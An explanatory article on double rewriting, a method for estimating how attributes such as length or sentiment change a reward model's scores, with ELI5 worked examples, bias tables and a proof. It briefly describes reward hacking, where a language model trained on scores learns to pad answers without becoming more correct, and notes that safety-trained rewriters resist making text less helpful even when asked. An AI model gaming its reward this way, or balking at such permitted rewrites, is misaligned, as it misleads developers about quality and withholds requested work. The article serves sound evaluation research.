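# Double rewriting to cancel artifacts when measuring what a reward model rewards

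## What goes wrong when a reward model is tested with rewritten text?

Double rewriting is a method for measuring how much one property of a text, such as its length or positive tone, changes the score that a reward model gives it. A reward model, usually built on a language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is meant to be higher for better responses. Developers use this number as a cheaper substitute for asking people which responses they prefer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

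Most reward models learn from comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the model until the marked response tends to score higher. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the common training loss as −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where R is the reward, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the other one, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's scores are the signal that trains a language model. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to compare finished systems.

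All of these uses favour whatever raises the score, but the score alone doesn't show what raised it. A developer who wanted to reward helpfulness may have ended up rewarding long answers. The training data make such shortcuts easy to learn. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset and found that when only one of two responses used a list-like structure, annotators had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists were presumably clearer than the prose they were compared with, but a reward model that gives extra points for any list fits the data almost as well as one that rewards clarity.

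In an example from He and colleagues, one answer reads "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and a padded version adds a second sentence that repeats the first in other words. If the padded version scores higher, a language model trained on those scores will learn to pad. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, describe the same mechanism for length and confidence. They use the field's usual name for it, reward hacking, which means that the scores go up while the answers get no more correct. It therefore helps to know which properties of a response raise its score, and by how much, before relying on a reward model.

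### Attributes, counterfactuals and average effects

The attribute, written W, is the property under study, and it equals 1 if a response has that property and 0 if it does not. Length is a matter of degree, but a threshold, such as a number of characters, can split responses into long and short. Whether a response has an attribute can also depend on the prompt. For example, a recipe is helpful if the prompt asks about cooking but not if it asks about history.

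Measuring the effect of an attribute W on the score ideally requires two versions of the same response, Y(1) with the attribute and Y(0) without it, that are identical in every other respect. If W is positive sentiment, for example, Y(1) and Y(0) have the same topic, reading level and even spelling mistakes. Any real dataset contains only one of the two. The other is the counterfactual response, the text that would have existed if the attribute had been different.

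The effect of W is then an average difference in reward between the two versions. Reber and colleagues distinguish three such averages. Their names come from medical statistics, where the "treatment" is typically a drug, but here it is the attribute.

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

E stands for the average over prompts X and their responses. The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all responses. The effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that originally had the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) only those that lacked it. All three subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, so a positive number means the attribute raises the reward. The ATE is the mean of the ATT and ATU, weighted by the shares of responses that have and lack the attribute.

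These averages can differ considerably. Lengthening a curt answer might raise its score by several points, while trimming a long one might not lower it at all. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the averages to agree, and they recommend choosing the one that fits the question. For instance, someone worried that training will lengthen short answers mainly needs the ATU.

### Why a simple comparison of averages misleads

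The quickest test is to label each response in a dataset as having the attribute or not, then subtract the mean reward of the responses without it from the mean reward of those with it. This naive estimate requires no counterfactuals.

Suppose the dataset consists of film reviews, and 60 of the 100 negative reviews contain typos but only 20 of the 100 positive ones do. Suppose also that the reward model ignores sentiment and gives every review 10 points, minus 2 if it contains typos. The negative reviews then average 8.8 points and the positive ones 9.6, so the naive estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is +0.8, although the true effect is 0.

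A larger sample does not correct this error, because it comes from confounding, a correlation in the data between the attribute and some other property that affects the reward. With a million reviews in the same proportions, the estimate would still be +0.8, with a narrower margin of error. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the same reward model took 0.8 points off every positive review, the naive estimate would be 0.

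Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which helpful responses tend to be longer. On that dataset, a reward model that responds only to length will appear to reward helpfulness. Training a language model on its scores will then produce longer answers, but not necessarily better ones.

An analyst could try to correct for this statistically by counting the typos and comparing only reviews with the same number. But the analyst would have to identify and measure every property that might matter, and text has a great many. Reber and colleagues note that such methods often need complex adjustments and strong assumptions. Rewriting seems to avoid this problem.

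### Rewriting the text, and what the rewriter adds

If the counterfactual response is missing, a language model can write it. Give the rewriter a negative review and ask for a positive one, then score both. Let Re(x, y, w) stand for the rewriter's version of response y to prompt x, with the attribute set to w. For each original, the comparison is

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(x, y, 0)) if the original has the attribute, and

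R(x, Re(x, y, 1)) − R(x, y) if it lacks it.

The average of these differences is the single-rewrite estimate. It deals with confounding by comparing each review with a rewritten version of itself instead of with other people's reviews. This estimate would be enough if the rewriter changed only the attribute.

Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used as rewriter, to adjust the response but "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o changed other things anyway. One answer, about keeping objects cool in aluminium foil, contained the typo "form" for "from". When GPT-4o lengthened the answer, it also corrected the typo. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave the original 0.079 and the rewrite 0.095, and we can't tell from these scores how much of the increase came from length and how much from spelling. In another case, GPT-4o was asked to shorten a film review full of HTML line-break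 tags left over from a web page, and it also removed the tags.

Changes like these, which the rewriter makes on top of the requested one, are artifacts. Some do much more than tidy the text. In a dataset of assistant dialogues, one response apologised for not understanding the term "task rabbit" and asked the user to explain it. GPT-4o, asked only to make the sentiment positive, replaced the apology with an explanation of what Task Rabbit is. The ArmoRM score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, probably because of the explanation rather than the more positive sentiment. GPT-4o so often answered questions instead of rewriting them that Reber and colleagues added an explicit instruction against it.

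Artifacts can lower a score too. One reviewer called a film the worst movie and said he was being kind by giving it 2 instead of 1. Asked for a positive version, GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating at 2, and the reward model's score fell from 0.088 to 0.078. My best guess is that the score fell because the rewritten review contradicts itself, not because it is more positive, though a single pair cannot settle this.

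Whether a change counts as part of the attribute W or as an artifact depends partly on how W is defined. When GPT-4o lengthened a list of advantages of "ssd's", it also corrected the term to "SSDs" and spelled out the abbreviation. The correction is plainly an artifact, but the spelled-out name arguably belongs to the attribute, because an answer can hardly get longer without saying something more. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction determines what W means, and they advise reading samples of the rewrites and revising the instruction until the changes look right.

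Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, also change a text's style when they rewrite it. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style before and after. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. First-person pronouns and contractions became rarer, words became longer and vocabulary more varied, even when the prompt asked only for a rewrite and not for improvement. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the shifts 32% smaller on average but did not change their direction. These prompts gave the models far more freedom than an instruction to change one attribute and nothing else, so the study is better evidence for the direction of artifacts than for their size in a reward-model test.

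Stricter instructions do not remove the problem either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays from 2021 and asked three language models for several kinds of revision, including grammar corrections that should leave the content alone. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps" America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps" from the second. The models also had an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged bigger changes. Still, their revisions moved the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' own revisions were smaller and varied in direction.

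Artifacts can bias the measurement because they change the text in a common direction. A rewriter that always polishes shifts the average score, whereas the effects of one that added typos as often as it removed them could average out over a few thousand responses. In the conference version of *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) therefore warn of substantial bias in the reward model's measured sensitivity.

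In the invented film reviews, suppose the rewriter flips the sentiment perfectly but also fixes every typo. The negative originals average 8.8 points and their positive rewrites average 10, so the estimated ATU is +1.2. The positive originals average 9.6 and their negative rewrites average 10, so the estimated ATT is −0.4. With equal numbers of both, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE is +0.4. All three estimates should be 0, because the reward model ignores sentiment. Rewriting has removed the confounding but introduced a different bias, whose sign depends on the direction of the rewrite.

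For a single response, Reber and colleagues define the rewrite error as the reward of the actual rewrite minus the reward of the ideal counterfactual:

ε_w = R(x, Re(x, y, w)) − R(x, y(w))

Here y(w) is the response with the attribute set to w and everything else unchanged. For a negative review with typos, the ideal positive counterfactual keeps the typos and scores 8. The actual rewrite scores 10, so the error is 2. For a review without typos, the error is 0.

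The error is easy to calculate in the invented case because the scoring rule is known and the ideal text is easy to imagine. With a real reward model, an analyst can get the first term of the formula by running the rewriter, but the second term requires the ideal counterfactual, and an analyst who had that text wouldn't need the rewriter. People could write more careful counterfactuals by hand, as researchers have done with restaurant reviews, but Reber and colleagues point out that this is hard to extend to many attributes and datasets.

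Double rewriting aims to put the same error on both sides of the comparison, so that it cancels without being measured. The rewriter changes the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The analyst compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the original. In the invented reviews, both rewrites would be free of typos and score 10, so the estimate would be 0, which is the true effect.

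## How does comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite work?

Double rewriting starts from a set of prompts and responses, which can be the same data that a naive estimate would use. The algorithm of Reber and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Label each response 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it.
2. Have the rewriter flip the attribute, which produces the first rewrite.
3. Give the first rewrite back to the rewriter and have it flip the attribute again. The result is the second rewrite, which should have the same label as the original.
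4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, as responses to the original prompt.
5. Subtract the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the rewrite with it.
6. Average these differences over the responses labelled 1 to estimate the ATT, and over those labelled 0 to estimate the ATU.
7. Weight the two averages by the size of their groups to estimate the ATE.

In symbols, a single response contributes

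R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(x, y, 0)) if W = 1, and

R(x, Re(x, y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 1), 0)) if W = 0.

In the nested expressions, the inner Re is the first rewrite, and the outer Re is the second, which flips the attribute back. The order of subtraction changes because the text with the attribute is the second rewrite when W = 1 and the first rewrite when W = 0. An analyst who always subtracted the first rewrite from the second would get the wrong sign for every response that lacked the attribute. If the two groups were the same size and had the same average effect, the estimated ATE would then be near zero, however strongly the reward model rewarded the attribute.

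Neither formula uses the original's score, R(x, y), so the analyst doesn't have to compute it. The original still supplies the content of both rewrites, and its label determines which group's average includes the difference. Leaving out the original's score helps only if the artifacts in the two rewrites change their scores by the same amount on average.

In one of the film reviews that Reber and colleagues print in full, the reviewer called *Such a Long Journey* well crafted and recommended it to people interested in India, but complained that the story was a jumble of subplots. The review counts as positive, so W = 1. GPT-4o first rewrote it as a negative review, which described the film as poorly crafted, kept the complaint and dropped the recommendation. GPT-4o then rewrote that version as a positive review, which described the film as beautifully crafted, turned the jumble into "a rich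 tapestry of subplots" and highly recommended it. ArmoRM scored the negative version 0.08983 and the second rewrite 0.11305, so this review adds a difference of +0.02322 to the average for positive reviews.

The second rewrite clearly doesn't restore the original. GPT-4o worked from the negative version, where nothing showed that the complaint about subplots came from the original, favourable review, so it turned the complaint into praise along with everything else. The method doesn't require the original wording to return, but here it measures the difference between a very negative review and a very positive one, and the original review was neither of these.

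The last step, the weighting, uses the numbers of responses with and without the attribute, n₁ and n₀:

ATE = n₁/(n₀ + n₁) × ATT + n₀/(n₀ + n₁) × ATU

This is the same as averaging all the signed differences at once, so the ATE depends on the dataset as well as the reward model. If the ATT of length is 0.1 and the ATU is 0.5, a dataset with 900 long and 100 short answers has an ATE of 0.14, while one with equal numbers of each has an ATE of 0.30.

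Wrong labels do less harm in double rewriting than in single rewriting. Suppose a short answer is labeled "long". The rewriter first shortens it, which may change little, and then lengthens the result. The difference between the two rewrites is still long minus short, although it is counted in the ATT instead of the ATU. Single rewriting would compare the short original with another short text and find almost no effect.

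A rewrite that fails to change the attribute is more of a problem, because no step of the algorithm tests for it. In HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with ratings for helpfulness and other qualities, one answer retells the story of Jesus talking to a woman at a well. The original and both rewrites scored 0.15391, so GPT-4o had apparently left the text unchanged both times. Such a text adds zero to the sum but still counts towards the group size, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

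### What the rewriter gets to read

Reber and colleagues ask a model to change one attribute of a text to a given value, such as longer or more positive, and to change nothing else. For the second rewrite, they ask for the opposite value. The same model writes both rewrites, so that its habits, such as correcting typos, can affect both.

The notation Re(x, y, w) includes the prompt x, but Reber and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the prompt in their experiments. They left it out for simplicity and list this as a limitation. A rewriter can probably make a text longer or more cheerful without knowing the question, but changing its helpfulness is harder because helpfulness depends on what the user asked.

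One response in HelpSteer is just "Horse racing". It is labeled "helpful", presumably because it answered its question exactly. When GPT-4o was asked for a less helpful version, it wrote a definition of the sport, and the ArmoRM score fell from 0.08179 to 0.04974. When it was asked to make the definition more helpful, it wrote a more enthusiastic one, which scored 0.04630. The double-rewrite difference is −0.00344, so this response counts as slight evidence that helpfulness lowers the reward. But neither rewrite gives the original's short, helpful answer, and the difference between them probably has little to do with helpfulness.

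Another difficulty is that language models with safety training tend not to make a text less helpful, even when asked. Reber and colleagues warn that someone has to read the rewrites to check whether the model followed the instruction.

### Eight answers worked by hand

ELI5 is a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Reber and colleagues used it to test length as the attribute, and they print eight randomly chosen answers with ArmoRM's score for each version. W = 1 means longer. In the last two columns below, a positive number means that the longer text scored higher.

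| Answer about | W | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball and cricket | 1 | 0.14019 | 0.13259 | 0.12511 | +0.00760 | −0.00748 |
| Differences in gravity | 1 | 0.07939 | 0.07770 | 0.08309 | +0.00169 | +0.00539 |
| The website Digg | 1 | 0.13708 | 0.11329 | 0.10987 | +0.02379 | −0.00342 |
| Nuking a hurricane | 1 | 0.13520 | 0.13426 | 0.13970 | +0.00094 | +0.00544 |
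| First-person shooters | 0 | 0.11672 | 0.15462 | 0.14736 | +0.03790 | +0.00726 |
| Advantages of SSDs | 0 | 0.13385 | 0.17354 | 0.16327 | +0.03969 | +0.01027 |
| Aluminium foil | 0 | 0.07861 | 0.09543 | 0.10411 | +0.01682 | −0.00868 |
| Industry and communism | 0 | 0.10642 | 0.12827 | 0.12078 | +0.02185 | +0.00749 |

The naive estimate uses only the originals. The four long ones average 0.1230 and the four short ones average 0.1089. The difference of 0.0141 would suggest that ArmoRM rewards length.

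For the single-rewrite estimate, the differences sum to 0.03402 for the four long answers and 0.11626 for the four short ones. Dividing each sum by four gives an ATT of 0.0085 and an ATU of 0.0291. The groups are the same size, so the ATE is the average of the two, 0.0188. By this estimate, ArmoRM appears to reward length even more than the naive estimate suggested, mainly when a short answer becomes longer.

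The double-rewrite differences are much smaller. For the long answers they sum to −0.00007, so the ATT is about zero. For the short ones they sum to 0.01634, which gives an ATU of 0.0041 and an ATE of 0.0020. The eight originals score between 0.079 and 0.140, so an effect of 0.002 is small on this scale. (Reward models use different scales, so for their main results Reber and colleagues report standardised differences, known as Cohen's d, instead of raw points.)

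The estimates differ for the answer about aluminium foil, in which GPT-4o corrected a typo while lengthening the text. In the single-rewrite estimate, the whole rise in score is attributed to length. But when GPT-4o shortened the text again, the score rose further, to 0.104. If length had caused the first rise, shortening the text should have lowered the score.

Eight texts can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are too few to support conclusions about ArmoRM. For example, leaving out the foil answer would raise the double-rewrite ATU from 0.0041 to 0.0083.

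The numbers may also be smaller because the two rewrites differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do. The original answer about SSDs was a bare list of advantages, but the second rewrite, which was supposed to be shortened, still explains that SSDs come in smaller sizes than hard disks and are ideal for compact devices. GPT-4o may not have brought the text all the way back to its original length. If so, part of the drop from 0.0291 to 0.0041 comes from the smaller difference in length. The scores alone can't separate this effect from the removal of artifacts.

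### From a check on the rewrites to an estimator

Rewriting a rewrite was originally a way to check whether the rewrites were perfect counterfactuals, an idea Reber and colleagues credit to the statistician Nikolaos Ignatiadis. If a rewriter changed only the attribute, flipping it twice would produce a text equivalent to the original, and the reward model should give both texts the same score.

Reber and colleagues found that ArmoRM's scores for GPT-4o's second rewrites were distributed differently from its scores for the originals, both when they tested length on ELI5 and when they tested sentiment on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant dialogues. On ELI5 the two distributions differed only slightly, but the gap between their means was large enough to make the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates very different. They then replaced the original with the second rewrite in the estimator.

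The check and the estimator are closely related. For a response that lacked the attribute, the single-rewrite difference minus the double-rewrite difference is

[R(first rewrite) − R(original)] − [R(first rewrite) − R(second rewrite)] = R(second rewrite) − R(original).

The right-hand side is the gap that Ignatiadis's check is meant to detect. In the ELI5 example, it averages 0.0250 for the short answers (the single-rewrite ATU of 0.0291 minus the double-rewrite ATU of 0.0041), so rewriting them twice raised their scores even though it was supposed to leave them unchanged. For responses that had the attribute, the gap is the original's score minus the second rewrite's. The long answers lost 0.0085 points on average, which accounts for their entire single-rewrite ATT.

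An original and its second rewrite can get the same score and still be quite different texts. The review of *Such a Long Journey* scored 0.11270 before the two rewrites and 0.11305 after them, although the reviewer's complaint about the plot had turned into praise. Similar scores therefore don't show that the rewriter changed only the intended attribute. In a summary for general readers, Reber and colleagues claim only that rewriting twice "helps reduce potential measurement errors", not that it eliminates them.

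### Judges that compare two responses

Some systems don't give each response a score of its own. A language model acting as a judge may read a prompt and two responses and return only its choice of the better one. In the 2024 version of their paper, Reber and colleagues extend the method to such judges. They write R(x, y₁, y₀) for the judge's preference for y₁ over y₀, and replace the subtraction with a direct comparison of the two rewrites:

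R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 0), 1), Re(x, y, 0)) if W = 1, and

R(x, Re(x, y, 1), Re(Re(x, y, 1), 0)) if W = 0.

The version with the attribute always takes the place of y₁. Averaging and weighting work as before. If the preference is the difference between two scores, R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀), the result equals the ordinary double-rewrite estimate.

If the judge returns 1 when it prefers y₁ and 0 when it prefers y₀, the average is the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute wins, so no effect means 0.5 rather than 0. A judge that tends to pick the first response it reads would appear to favour the attribute if the version with it always came first, so it makes sense to alternate the order.

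Bharadwaj and colleagues used the pairwise form. They had a language model rewrite ordinary GPT-4o answers to amplify one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A second rewrite then produced a new base answer, and they compared the amplified version with this new base instead of GPT-4o's original. Every pair started from a base answer, not from one chosen because it already had the feature, so their design resembles the ATU half of the algorithm. They used 100 questions for each feature and gave the pairs to four reward models and three language models as judges. People judged the same pairs, with three judgements per pair and a majority vote, so human and model preferences can be compared directly on pairs in which both texts had gone through the rewriter.

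For the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the amplified version scored higher. By this count, the longer rewrite scores higher in five of the eight ELI5 pairs, or 62.5%. Counting puts reward models and judges on a common scale, but it discards the size of the effect. A reward model that gave every answer with jargon a bonus of 0.001 points would score the jargon version higher in 100% of otherwise equal pairs, and so would a model that gave a bonus of 1 point.

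## Why should the artifacts cancel, and what has to be assumed?

The cancellation depends on one assumption about the rewriter and another about the reward model. Reber and colleagues express both through a model of a response, in which every property of the text belongs to one of three groups:

- W is the attribute, such as sentiment.
- Z covers the other properties that the rewriter never changes, such as topic and language.
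- ξ (the Greek letter xi) covers the other properties that the rewriter may change, such as spelling and grammar.

Y(W, Z, ξ) denotes the response. A division between Z and ξ has to exist, but the analyst doesn't need to list what belongs to each.

Whether a property belongs to Z or to ξ depends on the rewriter. In one film review full of typos, GPT-4o corrected "Audrye Hepburn" to "Audrey Hepburn" but left Ben Gazzara's surname as "Gazarra" in both rewrites. Since GPT-4o corrects some misspellings, spelling belongs to ξ. In the answer about Task Rabbit, GPT-4o replaced an apology with an explanation, so even the information in an answer belongs to ξ. The assumptions have to hold for everything in ξ, so they are more demanding when the rewriter changes more than it was asked to.

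### Assumption 1: artifacts don't depend on the direction of the rewrite

When the rewriter flips the attribute of Y(W, Z, ξ), the result has the same distribution as

Y(1 − W, Z, ξ′), with ξ′ drawn from P_Re.

P_Re is the distribution of the changeable properties after a rewrite, and it doesn't depend on W. It is a distribution rather than a fixed value because a language model's output varies from one response to the next.

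Suppose an assistant retypes letters in a warmer or colder tone and corrects spelling mistakes along the way. Assumption 1 holds if the assistant leaves as many mistakes in the warm letters as in the cold ones, which is always true if the assistant corrects every mistake. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute it is changing, so typos are a favourable case for the assumption.

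The formula is stricter than the description in words because P_Re does not depend on the ξ of the source text either. The rewriter therefore has to produce the same mix of spelling, grammar and formatting from a messy text as from a tidy one. This matters because the first rewrite starts from the original, while the second starts from a text the rewriter has already tidied. Both rewrites are equally free of typos if one pass removes them all, but the second has fewer if each pass removes only half of those remaining.

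### Assumption 2: the reward is a sum

Reber and colleagues assume that the reward splits into two parts:

R(X, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = R_WZ(X, W, Z) + R_ξ(X, ξ)

Additivity means that the reward is the sum of two terms, R_WZ, which depends on the attribute and the properties that rewriting leaves alone, and R_ξ, which depends on the properties that rewriting may change. For example, a teacher marks additively if they take off two marks for poor handwriting whatever the essay argues, but not if they take off those marks only when the essay argues for one side.

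Additivity still allows the attribute to interact with anything in Z. A reward model may reward length in answers about history but not in answers about cooking, because the topic belongs to Z. The prompt can also affect both parts, so typos may lower the reward more when the prompt asks for a job application than when it asks for a joke. But for a given prompt, typos must lower the reward by the same amount whether the text is positive or negative, and whatever its topic.

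The invented film reviews from earlier satisfy this assumption. R_WZ is 10 for every review, and R_ξ is −2 for a review with typos and 0 for a review without them.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to prompts and responses drawn independently from one population that contains responses both with and without the attribute. The reward must also be bounded, meaning that every score falls within fixed limits. Under these conditions and the two assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased and √n-consistent. Unbiased estimates average out to the true effect over many repeated samples. The typical error of √n-consistent estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many responses halve it.

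To follow the proof, take a response y = Y(1, z, ξ) that has the attribute. Let ξ′ be the changeable properties of the first rewrite and ξ″ those of the second. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

E[R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(x, y, 0))]

**Line 1.** = E[R(x, Y(1, z, ξ″)) − R(x, Y(0, z, ξ′))]

This line applies Assumption 1 to each rewrite. The first rewrite has lost the attribute and the second has regained it. Both keep z, and their other properties come from P_Re.

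**Line 2.** = E[R_WZ(x, 1, z) + R_ξ(x, ξ″) − R_WZ(x, 0, z) − R_ξ(x, ξ′)]

Assumption 2 splits each reward into its two parts.

**Line 3.** = R_WZ(x, 1, z) − R_WZ(x, 0, z)

Here the artifacts cancel. By Assumption 1, ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, so R_ξ(x, ξ′) and R_ξ(x, ξ″) have the same mean.

**Line 4.** = [R_WZ(x, 1, z) + R_ξ(x, ξ)] − [R_WZ(x, 0, z) + R_ξ(x, ξ)]

This adds and subtracts the same quantity, the contribution of the original's own spelling, formatting and so on. It needs no assumption.

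**Line 5.** = R(x, Y(1, z, ξ)) − R(x, Y(0, z, ξ))

Assumption 2 lets us recombine the parts into the true effect of the attribute on this response, with everything else as it was in the original.

Averaging the differences over the responses that had the attribute gives the ATT. For a response that lacked it, the first rewrite has the attribute and the second doesn't, so we subtract the second reward from the first, and the same five-line derivation gives the ATU. The ATE estimate is the average of all these signed differences, so it is unbiased too. As the sample grows, each average approaches its expected value by the law of large numbers. It does so at a 1/√n rate because the reward is bounded, which keeps the variance of the differences finite.

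Lines 4 and 5 matter because the two rewrites are usually tidy texts, whereas the ATT, ATU and ATE are about the originals, typos included. If a reward model gave positive reviews an extra point only when they contained no typos, two typo-free rewrites would differ by 1 point, even for an original whose typos meant that positive sentiment earned no extra point. The artifacts would cancel perfectly, but the estimate would describe typo-free texts instead of the originals. Additivity rules out this kind of interaction between sentiment and typos.

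The scores for the review that mentions Audrey Hepburn illustrate the cancellation. Reber and colleagues had added typos to 30% of its words, and the attribute was whether the review starts with a vowel. The original began with "It" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6, and the second began with "It" again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model strongly penalizes starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite difference is 0. Under the assumed model, the original and the second rewrite have the same W and Z, so the 2.0-point difference between them must come from ξ, which here presumably means the typos.

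### Unbiasedness needs less than the proof assumes

The proof gives both rewrites the same distribution of artifacts, but only line 3 needs the artifacts to match, and it needs only their mean rewards to be equal. If the other steps hold, the condition for an unbiased ATT is

E[R_ξ(X, ξ″) | W = 1] = E[R_ξ(X, ξ′) | W = 1]

The ATU needs the same equation with W = 0.

The artifacts can therefore be different. They still cancel if, for example, the first rewrites add bullet points that raise the reward by 0.3, and the second rewrites remove the bullet points but add a friendly closing sentence that also raises it by 0.3. Changes that the reward model ignores, such as replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones, don't affect the difference even if they occur in only one of the rewrites. The equation also uses averages over a group, so an artifact that raises the difference for one response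 can offset one that lowers it for another.

Reber and colleagues treat ξ′ and ξ″ as independent draws in their proof. This is almost certainly false in practice, because the rewriter writes the second rewrite from the first and will often keep its wording. The dependence changes the variance of the estimate but not its bias, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values even when the two quantities are related.

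However, using the same language model to write both texts does not guarantee equal means. For a positive original, the method compares a negative text written in one pass with a positive text written in two. The artifacts must have the same average effect on the reward even though the texts differ in both the direction of the final rewrite and the number of passes.

### Conditions built into the notation

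The formulas also contain conditions that are easy to miss because they look like definitions.

**The flip succeeds.** Line 1 requires the attribute of Re(x, y, w) to have the value w, so it is wrong for texts that the rewriter returns unchanged, like the HelpSteer answer about the woman at the well.

**The label is right.** The proof uses the label to choose the group and the order of subtraction. A wrong label therefore mixes the ATT with the ATU, but it affects the ATE less because the ATE includes both groups.

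**Z stays the same.** This is true by definition, since Z contains only what the rewriter never changes. So an analyst can't protect the result by declaring that a feature such as the topic belongs to Z. If the rewriter sometimes changes the topic, then the topic belongs to ξ, and the reward for it has to be additive. A reward model that rewards length only in answers about history would then violate Assumption 2, though it would satisfy the assumption if the rewriter never changed the topic.

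**The attribute comes in one version.** The model has a single Y(1, z, ξ), but a review can be positive in many ways, from mild approval to delight. The second rewrite of the *Such a Long Journey* review, for example, was much more strongly positive than the original. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on testing language models with edited prompts, connects this problem to treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption in causal inference that all versions of a treatment produce the same outcome. When they don't, the effect of the attribute has no unique value.

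*Compared to What?* lists several remedies from the causal-inference literature. One is to make the change more specific until its versions have the same effect, for instance by asking for mild approval instead of a positive tone. Another is to try several versions and show that the effect is stable across them. A third is to look for conditions under which the average effect over the versions is still meaningful. None of these removes artifacts, but they would make it clearer what a double-rewrite estimate measures.

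Reber and colleagues do not claim that all this holds for real rewriters and reward models. They call their assumptions "merely sufficient conditions" and say the theorem's purpose is to show that the method works in at least some situations. They had no reason to expect in advance that imperfect rewrites could yield a causal effect. I think this modest claim is the right one, because an analyst can't observe R_ξ directly to check whether the artifacts are worth the same in both rewrites.

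One can also bound the error instead of assuming that it cancels. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) models the scores of AI judges as a similar sum of quality, nuisance factors such as formatting, and noise. But it uses rewrites to change the nuisance factors while aiming to keep quality fixed, and it derives an upper bound on the error from imperfect rewrites and a finite sample.

### The bias of the three estimates

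The same model shows how far off the naive and single-rewrite estimates are when double rewriting works. The formulas below are a derivation from the model, not an experimental result. They use these quantities:

- o₁ is the mean of R_ξ over originals with the attribute.
- o₀ is the mean of R_ξ over originals without it.
- a is the mean of R_ξ over rewrites.
- p is the share of originals with the attribute.

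The derivation assumes that a is the same for both groups of responses. This follows from Assumption 1 if R_ξ does not depend on the prompt, or if both groups have similar prompts.

For an original with the attribute, the single-rewrite difference is

R_WZ(x, 1, z) + R_ξ(x, ξ) − R_WZ(x, 0, z) − R_ξ(x, ξ′).

The difference between the two R_WZ terms gives the true effect. The difference between the two R_ξ terms averages o₁ − a, which is the bias of the ATT. For an original without the attribute, the subtraction is reversed, so the bias is a − o₀. Weighting these two biases by p and 1 − p and adding them gives the bias of the ATE.

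The naive estimate compares different originals, so Z does not cancel. Let k be the part of the difference in mean reward between the two groups that comes from Z, for example because the positive reviews are about more popular topics. To keep the formula short, suppose Z affects the reward equally with and without the attribute.

| Estimate | Bias as an estimate of the ATT | Bias as an estimate of the ATU | Bias as an estimate of the ATE |
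|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | k + o₁ − o₀ | k + o₁ − o₀ | k + o₁ − o₀ |
| Single-rewrite | o₁ − a | a − o₀ | p(o₁ − a) + (1 − p)(a − o₀) |
| Double-rewrite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the invented film reviews, typos lower the scores of the positive originals by 0.4 points on average and those of the negative originals by 1.2, so o₁ is −0.4 and o₀ is −1.2. The rewriter fixes every typo, so a is 0, and the reviews differ in nothing else, so k is 0. With these values, the table gives a naive bias of +0.8 and single-rewrite biases of −0.4 for the ATT, +1.2 for the ATU and +0.4 for the ATE. These match the figures in the original example, where the true effect was 0.

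With equal numbers of both kinds of review, p is ½ and the single-rewrite bias of the ATE becomes

½(o₁ − a) + ½(a − o₀) = ½(o₁ − o₀).

The a cancels, so the reward for the rewriter's polish no longer affects the ATE. Half of the confounding from spelling and other changeable properties remains. The +0.4 in the film reviews is therefore half of the naive estimate's +0.8, and it would still be +0.4 if the rewriter also added formatting worth 5 points to every review.

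The single-rewrite ATE is therefore unbiased if the sample is balanced (p = ½) and the changeable properties are not confounded with the attribute (o₁ = o₀), even if the rewriter makes many other changes. Suppose 40% of both the positive and the negative reviews contained typos, so that o₁ and o₀ were both −0.8. The single-rewrite ATT would be −0.8 and the ATU +0.8, and they would average to the correct ATE of 0. But an analyst who wanted to know the effect of making negative reviews positive would need the ATU, which would still be wrong by 0.8 points.

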